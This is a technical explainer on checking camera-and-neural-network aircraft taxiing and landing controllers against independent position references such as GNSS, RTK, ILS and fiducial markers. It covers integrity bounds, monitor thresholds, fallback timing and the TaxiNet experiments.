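# Satellite positioning, landing beams, markers and surveyed maps as checks on camera-based controllers

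## What is an independent position reference, and what does it check?

An independent position reference is a source of position that has no learned component and that engineers use to check a vehicle steered by a camera and a neural network. The reference may be satellite navigation, a radio landing beam or a printed marker, sometimes combined with a surveyed map. Software called the monitor uses this position to decide whether the camera and network may keep steering. If not, a simpler action takes over. An aircraft on the ground brakes, and one about to land abandons the approach and climbs away, which pilots call a go-around.

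*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing. The camera feeds colour images of 360 by 200 pixels to a network of about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The network outputs the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these into steering commands.

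Suppose a shadow unlike anything in the training images falls across the tarmac and shifts the network's position estimate eight metres to the right. The controller, working as designed, steers left until the estimated error is zero. If the estimate is the true cross-track error *c* plus a bias *b*, driving it to zero makes *c* equal to −*b*, so the aircraft settles eight metres left of the centreline. Every signal in the steering loop is now consistent with a perfect track. The only equipment on board that shows the error is a satellite receiver used with the stored coordinates of the centreline. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration at the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which engineers deliberately caused failures of this kind by training a network only on morning images and running it in the afternoon.

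### Why testing in advance falls short

The aviation software standard DO-178C requires evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then look for code that no test has reached, since it may perform a function nobody asked for. This method depends on matching lines of code to what engineers intended, which isn't possible for a neural network. Its code is a long series of multiplications and additions, a few images are enough to run nearly all of it, and its behaviour depends on parameters that no engineer wrote. Cofer concluded in 2020 that nothing in a learned component's source code traces back to design intent, and that engineers could not yet rely on code coverage or formal proof to rule out unexpected behaviour.

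Proving that a camera-based controller is safe is difficult because a proof about the whole control loop needs a mathematical description of what the camera may photograph and what the network will make of it. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a study of Boeing's experimental taxiing network TaxiNet, names this modelling as its main challenge, although one of its safety properties is simply that the aircraft shall never turn more than 35 degrees from the centreline. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidelines still set numerous assurance objectives for systems of this type, as He and Schumann note in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*.

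Run-time assurance, also called a Simplex architecture, limits the effects of the network's errors without proving the network correct. It has three parts: the untrusted controller, a monitor, and a fallback simple enough to verify by ordinary means. ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft, sets out the scheme for any function too complex to certify directly. The network supplies the performance, but the safety argument rests on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so engineers don't have to foresee how the network will fail. Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the component they guard. A position reference is good evidence that they can, at least for the monitor, because the main calculation is subtracting one position from another. The harder problem is then the reference itself, since the result is only as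 good as the position it provides.

Besides the state of the vehicle, Cofer lists the network's inputs, internal activations and outputs as things that can be monitored. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) monitors the outputs by testing whether the runway corners that a network has located fit the known shape of the runway. This test catches a misplaced corner, but it can't catch an error that moves all the corners to where they would appear from some other aircraft position, because they still fit the runway's shape. A position reference outside the camera can reveal that error, whatever its cause. It checks only position, though, so the cross-track error can be zero even when a truck is parked on the centreline.

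### The five references

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS, give coordinates. A receiver times the arrival of coded signals from at least four satellites, converts the times into distances, and solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its inexpensive clock. The position is usually accurate to within a few metres under open sky.

Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) gives coordinates to within centimetres. Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* that RTK measures distance using the satellite's carrier wave, which has a wavelength of 19 centimetres, while an ordinary receiver uses code elements equivalent to 300 metres. RTK also needs a base station at a surveyed point nearby. The base station's measurements contain most of the same errors as the receiver's, so subtracting one set from the other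 removes the errors they share.

An instrument landing system (ILS) measures an aircraft's horizontal and vertical deviation from the approach path as angles. Antennas near the runway transmit overlapping beams, and a receiver in the aircraft compares their signals to find the deviation. The same angle corresponds to a larger distance from the path when the aircraft is far from the runway than when it is close. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) lists camera-based landing, ILS and GPS as three solutions for landing guidance.

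A fiducial marker is a printed pattern of known size, identity and position. An ordinary image-processing algorithm finds the marker's corners in a picture and uses their arrangement to calculate the camera's pose (its position and orientation) relative to the marker. This method still depends on a camera, but it doesn't use a neural network.

A surveyed map records where the centreline, the runway edge or a marker lies. It does not measure the vehicle's position, so it can yield a cross-track error only after another source has supplied that position. Saleh and colleagues count high-definition road maps among the sources of absolute position, provided a camera, radar or laser scanner matches the landmarks around the vehicle to objects in the map.

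### Accuracy and integrity

Engineers judge such sources using terms that were developed in aviation and now also apply to road vehicles. Accuracy is the error that a source stays within 95 per cent of the time. Integrity is how far a user can trust the source, including its ability to warn when nobody should use it. Integrity requirements concern rare errors, and Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's encyclopedia of satellite navigation, places them between the 99.999th and the 99.9999999th percentile of the error.

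Three quantities define an integrity requirement. The alert limit is the largest position error the operation can tolerate. The time to alert is the longest allowed delay between a dangerous error and the warning. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the user gets no warning within the time to alert.

EGNOS, a European system, broadcasts corrections and error bounds for GPS from geostationary satellites. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists what international rules require for a Category I precision approach, in which the pilot must have the runway in sight at a height no lower than 60 metres. The requirements are a horizontal accuracy of 16 metres, a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres, a time to alert of 6 seconds and an integrity risk of at most 2 in 10 million per approach.

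A receiver could be accurate to within 3 metres on 999 approaches out of 1,000 and, on the remaining one, give a position 60 metres off with no warning. Its accuracy would be more than five times better than the rule requires, but its integrity risk would be 1 in 1,000 per approach, 5,000 times the limit.

The receiver's good record does not reveal the problem. If its errors followed a bell curve with 95 per cent of them inside 3 metres, an error of 40 metres would lie more than 25 standard deviations out and would almost never occur. The danger comes from faults, whose errors follow a different distribution from the daily noise. Trials alone cannot rule out such faults, because engineers would have to fly about 15 million approaches without a failure to show a risk as low as 2 in 10 million with 95 per cent confidence. They have to rely on an analysis of what can go wrong.

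### Protection level, availability and continuity

A vehicle in operation cannot know its true position error, so its receiver calculates a protection level, a bound that the error exceeds with a probability no greater than the allowed integrity risk. The receiver calculates this bound from the arrangement of the satellites in the sky and the expected size of each error. In one standard form, which Navipedia quotes for receivers that work without outside help, the protection level does not depend on the actual measurements, so it is a prediction of how large the error could be under a set of assumptions.

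The reference is available for an operation if its protection level is below the alert limit. If the protection level is above the limit, the reference is unavailable, even if the position is in fact accurate. Availability is the share of time that the protection level is below the limit, and the rules for Category I require between 99 and 99.999 per cent. Continuity is the probability that a reference available at the start of a manoeuvre stays available to its end. For Category I, the chance of an interruption may not exceed 8 in a million in any 15 seconds. The distinction matters to a monitor because a reference that is missing before the camera takes control only delays the operation, while losing it partway down the approach forces a decision.

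Availability always refers to a particular operation. For a mid-size car on a freeway, Saleh and colleagues cite a required lateral accuracy of 0.24 metres and a lateral alert limit of 0.72 metres, at a failure rate of 1 in 100 million per hour. A horizontal protection level of 10 metres would be well within the limit for the Category I approach but far too large for the car.

### The Stanford diagram

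Engineers show all this in a plot that researchers at Stanford University devised for WAAS, the American counterpart of EGNOS. Each sample is a point, with the true position error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. The protection level bounds the error for points above the diagonal but not for those below it. A vertical line and a horizontal line mark the alert limit, which is 40 metres in the table's examples.

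| Region | Condition | Example: true error | Example: protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | error within protection level, protection level within alert limit | 2 m | 15 m |
| Unavailable | protection level above alert limit | 2 m | 55 m |
| Misleading | error above protection level but within alert limit | 20 m | 15 m |
| Hazardously misleading | error above alert limit, protection level still within it | 60 m | 15 m |

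Losing a position reference causes delay, but that is safer than being misled by it. During a geomagnetic storm on 21 October 2023, the protection levels of EGNOS users rose above the alert limit in parts of northern and southern Europe, and the service became unavailable there, as its designers intended. The European Union reports no case, anywhere in the service area, in which these ionospheric disturbances produced an error beyond the alert limit without a timely warning.

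Usage varies at the lower end of the table. In Navipedia, "hazardously misleading" means only errors beyond the alert limit, whereas a National Academies document on WAAS certification applies the term to any error beyond the protection level. The second definition is stricter. If an aircraft is 20 metres off with a stated bound of 15 metres and comes to no harm, the bound is still wrong, and the next error may be larger.

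A diagram with no misleading points can still hide bad measurements. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006) observe in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* that the usual version uses all the satellites in view, so good measurements can mask one whose error exceeds its bound. That error might not be masked for a receiver that has lost a few of the good satellites. They therefore recalculated the position and the protection level every second for every combination of four or more satellites. On one difficult day in the Canary Islands, an EGNOS test system not meant for safety use produced no misleading points on the conventional plot but a great many on the plot of all combinations. The operational EGNOS signal passed the harder test at six European sites.

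The diagram also requires the true position, which engineers get by placing a receiver at a surveyed point. A monitor on a moving aircraft has only the protection level, which gives a point's height on the diagram but not its distance to the right. The monitor can therefore detect the unavailable region but can't distinguish the normal region from the two misleading ones, so using it depends on the work that made those two improbable. The protection level is also one term in a separate calculation of how large a disagreement with the camera should count as the camera's fault.

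### What the absence of learning provides

The first benefit of a non-learned source is that it has a fault model, which lists the ways it can go wrong and the size and likelihood of each. For satellite positioning, the European Union's list includes satellite clocks, orbits, distorted signals, the upper and lower atmosphere, reflections from buildings, and interference. Simple rules predict some of these errors. For a satellite 5 degrees above the horizon, the ionospheric error is about three times that for one overhead, and the error from the lower atmosphere is about ten times. No comparable rule predicts how far a given shadow will shift a network's estimate. The design is also traceable, because each step in the receiver's software carries out a known equation for a stated purpose, and the methods of DO-178C apply to the software.

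Conventional engineering does not automatically provide a fault model, though. The National Academies document ranks the need for threat models (descriptions of the events that could harm a user) as the most important lesson of certifying WAAS, and says that the project at first lacked these more than anything else. A bound also covers only the faults in the model. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), part of an avionics manual, warns that if a transmitter of false signals fully captures a receiver without being detected, it can cause misleading guidance for as long as the signals last. A protection level that depends on satellite geometry and expected errors may stay small during that time.

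Engineers also have to establish, for each installation, that the reference is independent of the camera. A single fault or condition, known as a common cause, can corrupt both. For example, glare on a lens can spoil both the network's image and the image of a fiducial marker. In Cofer's design, the satellite monitor calculates cross-track error by adding up measured velocity, but a conventional vision algorithm that detects the centreline resets the monitor's position from time to time, so part of the satellite estimate comes from an image. A shared error can also come from the training data. If engineers labelled the training images using a map whose centreline was two metres off, the network would learn that offset, and a monitor using the same map would agree with it.

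## When does a disagreement justify taking control from the camera?

A monitor can use a position reference in two ways. A state monitor uses only the reference to check whether the vehicle is near a boundary, such as the edge of the runway. A consistency monitor compares the camera's estimate with the reference and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount.

If a shadow shifts the network's position estimate by eight metres, a consistency monitor raises an alarm at its next test, while the aircraft is still on the centreline. A state monitor does not react until the aircraft has drifted towards the edge. But if a tyre bursts and drags the aircraft sideways while the camera is working correctly, the camera and the reference agree on the growing offset, and only the state monitor triggers the fallback.

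### What each monitor misses

A state monitor responds to danger whatever the cause. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, is one example. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup controller as a predefined roll and pull. State monitors act late, however. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, because of inertia and delays, the safety controller may already be unable to prevent a violation when it takes over.

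A consistency monitor acts earlier, but it misses errors below its threshold, errors that the camera and the reference share, and faults in the steering. It also responds to camera errors that would never have taken the vehicle off the runway.

A disagreement between two sources does not show which one is faulty. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison, but treats the satellite position as the suspect source. Its detector checks that position against network signals and motion sensors, and after an alarm it substitutes a position recovered from them. A third source can help identify which source is wrong. *IM-GIV* (2024) tests the satellite, inertial and camera measurements separately, so an alarm points to one sensor.

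When only two position sources disagree, either could be wrong, so the choice of fallback matters. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) presents two fallbacks for a network that guides a taxiing aircraft: steering by a GPS-based position, and slowing the aircraft. If a GPS error caused the disagreement, the first fallback would steer the aircraft by the faulty position. Braking in a straight line needs neither position. A disagreement alone can therefore justify braking, but engineers need separate evidence that the reference is right before using it to steer.

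### The comparison test and its bound

Let *x* be the vehicle's true offset from the centreline. The camera's estimate is *x* + e_c and the reference's is *x* + e_r, where e_c and e_r are their errors. Subtracting one from the other gives

d = e_c − e_r.

The unknown true offset cancels. Suppose that in normal operation the two errors are independent, average zero and follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_c and σ_r. The variance of d is then the sum of the two variances, and the alarm threshold is

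T = k·√(σ_c² + σ_r²),

where k is a number of standard deviations that engineers choose to give an acceptable false-alarm rate. For σ_c = 0.5 m and σ_r = 0.3 m, the standard deviation of d is 0.58 m. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per test requires a k of about 4.42, so T is about 2.6 m.

If no alarm sounds, |d| is at most T. Since e_c = d + e_r, the camera's error can't exceed the sum of |d| and |e_r|. The reference's protection level, PL_r, bounds |e_r| except with the reference's integrity risk. With the same exception,

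|e_c| ≤ T + PL_r.

With a protection level of 1.6 m, a camera error of up to about 4.2 m can pass the test, but one that large passes only if the reference is wrong by 1.6 m in the same direction. With the reference's ordinary scatter, a camera error of 2.6 m passes about half of all tests, one of 3 m passes about 8 per cent, and one of 3.5 m passes about 1 in 1,000.

Satellite receivers already use a test with this structure to find a faulty satellite. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (Dunik and Orejas, 2024) describes a receiver that compares the position from all satellites with positions that each leave one satellite out. Its protection level is the alarm threshold plus a bound on the error of the position that leaves one out. The threshold can use ordinary error figures because it affects only the false-alarm rate, but the bound requires stricter figures.

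The camera test allows the same division, which helps because σ_c is its least certain number. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) note in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* that historical monitoring supports the fault probabilities of satellites, but that no comparable statistics exist for the image points a neural network locates. Setting σ_c too low causes too many false alarms, and setting it too high makes the threshold looser than necessary, but T + PL_r remains a valid bound because the proof does not use σ_c. By contrast, the runway-shape test in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* has no outside reference and depends on well-calibrated uncertainties from the network.

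Whether 4.2 m is good enough depends on the task. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing required TaxiNet to keep within 1.5 m of the centreline. A camera error of 2 m can break that requirement, yet it would trigger an alarm in only about 3 per cent of tests. Even a perfect reference would lower the threshold only to 2.2 m, because most of it comes from the camera's own scatter. Engineers would have to reduce σ_c to 0.34 m to bound the error at 1.5 m with a perfect reference and the same false-alarm rate.

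The value of k also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but real errors often have heavier tails. *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) found significantly heavy tails in the ordinary errors of the satellite data it searched for clock faults. With such tails, differences beyond 4.42 standard deviations would occur in more than 1 in 100,000 tests. Engineers can use a wider bell curve that covers the tails, but Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* that this can inflate protection levels and reduce availability.

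### Shared errors and misaligned measurements

If the camera and reference errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference d becomes σ_c² + σ_r² − 2ρσ_cσ_r. At ρ = 0.5, its standard deviation falls from 0.58 m to 0.44 m. The sources agree more closely than their separate errors would suggest because the shared error cancels in the subtraction.

The bound still holds with this correlation as long as PL_r covers the shared error. However, a satellite receiver's protection level does not include map errors, so a shared map error of 2 m raises the largest camera error that can pass the check from 4.2 m to 6.2 m.

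A reference that combines several sensors can have a similar problem internally. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical system whose current error is small but whose stated uncertainty is systematically too small, because a dependence between its sensors was overlooked. Nothing hazardous happens at that moment, but independent validation could still contradict the stated uncertainty. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds shared power, processors, memory, communication and timing to the dependencies that a safety case must analyse.

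The two positions must also refer to the same moment and the same point on the vehicle for the subtraction to be meaningful. An aircraft flying at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees moves sideways at 0.87 m/s, so a timing mismatch of 0.2 seconds adds 0.17 m to the difference. To avoid this, the monitor can store recent reference positions with their time stamps and interpolate to the moment when the camera took the image. The scheme for positioning vehicles in road tunnels in *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) calls for the fallback when the timing is invalid, but only for a degraded state when the protection level exceeds the alert limit.

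TaxiNet's camera is on the right wing, while the satellite antenna may be on the fuselage, so the monitor has to convert both positions to one point, such as the nose wheel. If the antenna is *a* metres ahead of that point and *b* metres to its right, its sideways offset from the point is *a*·sin θ + *b*·cos θ, where θ is the heading error. For an antenna four metres behind the nose wheel, a 2-degree mistake in θ adds 0.14 m of error. A leftover constant offset of 0.3 m would make false alarms about five times as frequent in the worked example, and engineers would have to add that offset to the bound.

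### Repeated tests

A monitor that runs ten tests per second runs 36,000 in an hour, so a small false-alarm rate per test can still produce frequent alarms. The table uses the same errors as the worked example and assumes that successive tests are independent.

| False-alarm rate per test | k | Threshold | Camera error that can pass | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.29 | 1.9 m | 3.5 m | 100 seconds |
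| 1 in 100,000 | 4.42 | 2.6 m | 4.2 m | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.33 | 3.1 m | 4.7 m | 12 days |

Making the false-alarm rate 100 times lower increases the allowed camera error by only about half a metre. *IM-GIV* uses a stricter rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour. Spread over 36,000 independent tests, that rate would require a k of about 6.3 and allow camera errors up to 5.3 m.

In practice successive tests are correlated. Dunik and Orejas note that models of satellite errors often use a time constant of about 100 seconds, so the error in one second closely resembles the error in the next. If no false alarm occurred a second ago, one is unlikely now. They consider an allowance of 4 false alarms in a million per 15 seconds, with one test per second. Dividing the allowance by 15 to get the rate for each test is stricter than necessary. A common alternative treats the whole 15 seconds as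 a single test, which is too lenient. In their simulation the correct rate per test was about five times the strict rate, and the common method's rate was about three times the correct one. This had only a small effect on the error bound, as the largest vertical protection level was roughly 19 metres, about 30 centimetres too low.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, avoid the problem by calibrating on whole runs. They simulated an aircraft taxiing in changing weather and counted a camera error above 1.3 m in position or 7 degrees in heading as a fault. From each of 100 runs they took the monitor's score at the first fault, if any, and used these scores to set the alarm rule. Each run supplies at most one score, so correlation within a run does not matter. In 900 further runs, the share of faults the monitor missed stayed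 within the calculated bound. False alarms were close to zero even when they allowed the monitor to miss only 5 per cent of faults. Their score came from a second neural network, but the method could also calibrate a threshold on d. The guarantee weakens if the weather in service differs from that in the calibration runs.

A simpler remedy is a persistence filter, which triggers the fallback only after several consecutive tests exceed the threshold. A single bad image therefore cannot cause a switch. If tests were independent, requiring two in a row would keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1 in 100,000 with a k of 2.95. The threshold would fall to 1.7 m, and only errors up to 3.3 m could persist through both tests without an alarm. But satellite errors change slowly, so one false exceedance is usually followed by another, which removes much of this gain. The filter also delays the alarm,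 and an intermittent error can keep resetting its count.

### The time and distance budget

A state monitor has to trigger the fallback while there is still room to stop. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) models a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 m/s and moves sideways at its speed multiplied by the sine of its heading error. With speed *v*, heading error θ, time to alert τ, braking deceleration *a* and lateral limit *L*, the same model gives the condition for staying within the limit:

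present offset + PL_r ≤ L − v·τ·sin θ − (v²/2a)·sin θ.

An aircraft moving at 5 m/s with a constant heading error of 10 degrees needs 12.5 m to stop if it brakes at 1 m/s², and it drifts 2.2 m sideways while braking. It drifts another 5.2 m during a time to alert of 6 seconds. If the lateral limit is 10 m, that leaves 2.6 m for the present offset and the protection level together.

If the protection level is 1.6 m, the monitor has to trigger when the reference shows the aircraft more than 1.0 m from the centreline. That is tighter than Boeing's 1.5 m tracking requirement, so the fallback could take control of an aircraft that was meeting that requirement.

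A shorter time to alert would help. In *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, Renazé, Bourga and colleagues divide the 6 seconds that EGNOS allows into 5.2 for the system and 0.8 for the user's equipment. Ground stations make one observation per second, so a fault may go unobserved for up to a second. After processing, it may take up to another second for the warning's broadcast slot to come up, and the message takes a second to transmit. Using faster computers and replacing the satellite links between ground stations with land lines could reduce the total to 4 seconds. A new short alert message could bring it close to 2.5 seconds, but would require changing the receiver standard.

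| Time to alert | Sideways drift before the alert | Left for offset and protection level | Offset allowed if the protection level is 1.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 5.2 m | 2.6 m | 1.0 m |
| 4 s | 3.5 m | 4.4 m | 2.8 m |
| 2.5 s | 2.2 m | 5.7 m | 4.1 m |
| 2 s | 1.7 m | 6.1 m | 4.5 m |

Halving the taxi speed helps more than any of these changes. At 2.5 m/s, 6.9 m remains even with a 6-second time to alert, because the aircraft drifts half as far before the alert and stops in a quarter of the distance.

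The budget assumes that the heading error stays constant, although a failed network may steer the aircraft further from the centreline. At a heading error of 35 degrees, the largest that TaxiNet's safety property allows, a 2-second time to alert and the braking would together use 12.9 m, more than the entire limit. The budget also assumes that the brakes reach full force at once and that the aircraft keeps its heading while stopping. It treats the aircraft as a point, so engineers must also subtract the distance from that point to the outermost wheel.

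In another respect the budget is cautious, because it uses the time to alert, a worst case, instead of the usual delay of a satellite position. It therefore covers a satellite fault that begins just as the camera fails and hides the drift. For a camera fault alone, a delay of half a second would use 0.4 m and leave 7.4 m. Engineers can justify the shorter delay only if they can show that simultaneous faults are sufficiently improbable, which is harder if both faults could have the same cause.

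The monitor's sampling also adds delay. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, switches to the safe controller when the vehicle could leave its safe region within two monitor periods. One period may pass before the monitor next samples the state, and the other gives the safe controller time to take over. In the example, with one position per second, the vehicle drifts 1.7 m sideways in two periods. At the 25 cycles per second that *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* achieved with its fault detector running, it drifts 7 cm.

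### The cost of a needless fallback

If camera faults are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose a fault occurs on one run in 1,000, and each run lasts two minutes with ten independent tests per second. If 1 test in 100,000 gives a false alarm, about 1.2 per cent of runs would have a false alarm, and only about 1 alarm in 13 would be genuine. Raising the threshold from 2.6 m to 2.9 m would make genuine and false alarms equally common. The fault rate is an assumption, and it is hard to replace with a measured one because of the lack of fault statistics that Beyer Bruvik and colleagues describe.

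Let *p* be the probability that the camera is dangerously wrong when an alarm sounds, *H* the expected harm of leaving it in control, and *C* the harm of taking control needlessly. Taking control is justified if *p*·*H* exceeds (1 − *p*)·*C*. If 1 alarm in 13 is genuine, *H* must be more than 12 times *C*. Braking from 5 m/s on an empty taxiway probably meets that condition, since leaving the paved surface is far worse than a short delay. *C* is larger if another aircraft is close behind.

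Some fallbacks are themselves hazardous. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its vision fails and could come down on a busy road. Their controller changes the normal flight path so that a safe landing place is always within reach. It must also allow for every camera error the monitor tolerates, so raising the tolerance makes normal operation more cautious but triggers the fallback less often. In their taxiing simulation, more than 80 per cent of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. This share is much higher than 1 in 13 partly because the simulation exposed the camera to bad weather far more often than one run in 1,000.

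*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* lists false interventions, safety violations and braking performance among the main outcomes of a proposed vehicle experiment. If false interventions weren't counted, a monitor could appear to perform perfectly by stopping every run at the start.

### Handing control back

If the same threshold governs both taking and returning control, the vehicle can alternate between controllers when the disagreement keeps crossing it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) warns that rapid switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) mentions a related problem, chattering, in safety filters, which modify a controller's commands instead of replacing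 the controller.

Hysteresis reduces switching back and forth by setting a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it. Jäger and colleagues use a dwell time, a minimum period in the fallback, for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement. After that period, the learned controller regains control only if its next action would keep the robot where the fallback could still recover it. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) presents a rule that returns control when the safety margin, at its present rate of change, would last for several more steps. This rule is a heuristic, which is acceptable because the takeover rule still protects the vehicle after control returns. A rule that guaranteed no new takeover during those steps could leave the fallback in control for longer than necessary.

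These rules test only the vehicle's state, which is not enough after a camera fault. An aircraft that has braked to a stop near the centreline is safe even if its camera is still useless. The monitor should also require the camera and the reference to agree for some time. In the worked example, engineers might require 100 consecutive differences below 1.2 m, about two standard deviations. If the errors were independent from test to test, a healthy camera would pass only about 2 per cent of the time. With a limit of 1.75 m, or three standard deviations, it would pass about 76 per cent of the time, while a camera with a constant error of 1.5 m would almost never pass.

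Some designs never return control after a takeover. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional Simplex architecture this way, but the paper's own design returns control and can retrain the neural controller during operation. If engineers retrain a camera network like this, they have to measure σ_c again, because the old figure describes a different network. Sinha and colleagues do not allow a return within a run, since their statistical guarantee extends only to the first fault. Under that rule, a taxiing aircraft has to stop and wait for a pilot or a tow. An aircraft that has abandoned a landing has to make another approach anyway, and the crew can decide before it begins whether to use the camera again.

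## What have aircraft taxiing experiments shown?

Much of the published evidence comes from TaxiNet, which Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. The name covers several networks that researchers trained on different images and usually run in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator that draws what a camera on the wing would see. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses taxiing, along with emergency braking, to test artificially generated camera images, but it attempts a safety proof only for braking.

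### How TaxiNet fails

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues searched for failures of TaxiNet. They simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, at random daylight hours and in random weather. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay within that distance. It passed in 55.2 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

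The researchers then repeated failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, and the aircraft passed every time. The steering controller was therefore adequate, and the network's errors had caused the failures. No position reference could do better with the same controller, because the true position has no error or delay.

Several causes of the network's errors would not have affected a satellite receiver. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft veered off completely about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the painted lines. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the camera image. The large swings in afternoon performance disappeared when Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in the simulator.

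Retraining the network on new images helped, but it left some failures in place:

| Training images | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New sample, spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New sample with more images from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still typically strayed several metres from the centreline at the intersection, and it did worse than the other two retrained versions over the rest of the runway. The researchers also retrained the network that had passed 82 per cent of runs, adding intersection images, and its pass rate fell to 73 per cent. Retraining to correct a known weakness can evidently create a new one elsewhere, so a monitor is still needed.

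### The Collins Aerospace demonstration

In the first phase of the DARPA programme, Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute on a monitor for Boeing's taxiing platform. Cofer describes three ways the system estimates cross-track error without a neural network. The preferred monitor adds up velocity measured by a GPS receiver. A conventional vision monitor finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns, and the system uses it when GPS is unavailable or has the larger expected error. If neither works, an inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate, though its error grows with time.

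A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. Software called the contingency manager then issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. Under NORMAL, how well the aircraft tracks the centreline depends on the network. SLOW or HALT can be triggered by the aircraft's present position or by the position where it would stop if it braked now. The software predicts that stopping position from stored braking profiles.

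The system uses SLOW to avoid stopping needlessly on a runway. At a lower speed the aircraft needs less room to stop, so the network has time to recover as new images arrive, and the monitor has time to reduce its uncertainty. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training images. Its result helps the system recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT, so the return to normal operation depends on the condition of the camera's input as well as the aircraft's position.

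The engineers tested the arrangement by running a network trained only on morning data at 16:00 and another trained only on afternoon data at 12:00. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The evidence is qualitative, consisting of pictures in the presentation and videos on the project's website. Neither source gives the number of runs, the cross-track errors or the rate of needless stops. The team's conference paper, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), also presents the work as a demonstration of how such technologies could ensure safe operation.

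The demonstration makes it credible that the parts work together when the camera fails badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often the monitor would miss a smaller failure. Cofer also reports no test in which the GPS signal and the network failed together, which is the case the other two monitors are meant to cover.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the software meets them. Such a proof can establish that the selector always picks the estimate with the highest stated confidence, but not that the stated confidence is accurate. If a faulty monitor reports a very small uncertainty, the selector will choose its estimate over those of two working monitors. Comparing the three estimates could reveal the faulty one, provided that their errors are independent.

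### How a vision error can reach the satellite monitor

In this design the errors are only partly independent, because the vision monitor resets the GPS monitor's position. The GPS monitor needs these resets because velocity doesn't show where the aircraft started, and because small velocity errors add up: an error of 5 cm/s produces 3 m of false offset in a minute. After a reset,

error of the GPS monitor = error of the vision monitor at the reset + velocity error added up since then.

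If the vision monitor has identified the wrong line, the GPS monitor starts with the same error. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, by Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, describes a line that could cause this error. In one of the paper's simulated morning runs, TaxiNet mistook a stripe at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. In a night run from the same starting point, the stripe was too dark to cause this mistake, and the aircraft taxied successfully.

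An edge detector might also mistake that stripe for the centreline, since it is a long painted line. A reset would then pass the error to the GPS monitor, and to the inertial monitor if it started from either estimate. All three monitors and the network could then indicate that the aircraft was on the centreline while it followed the stripe. Cofer reports no such case, but the published description does not rule it out.

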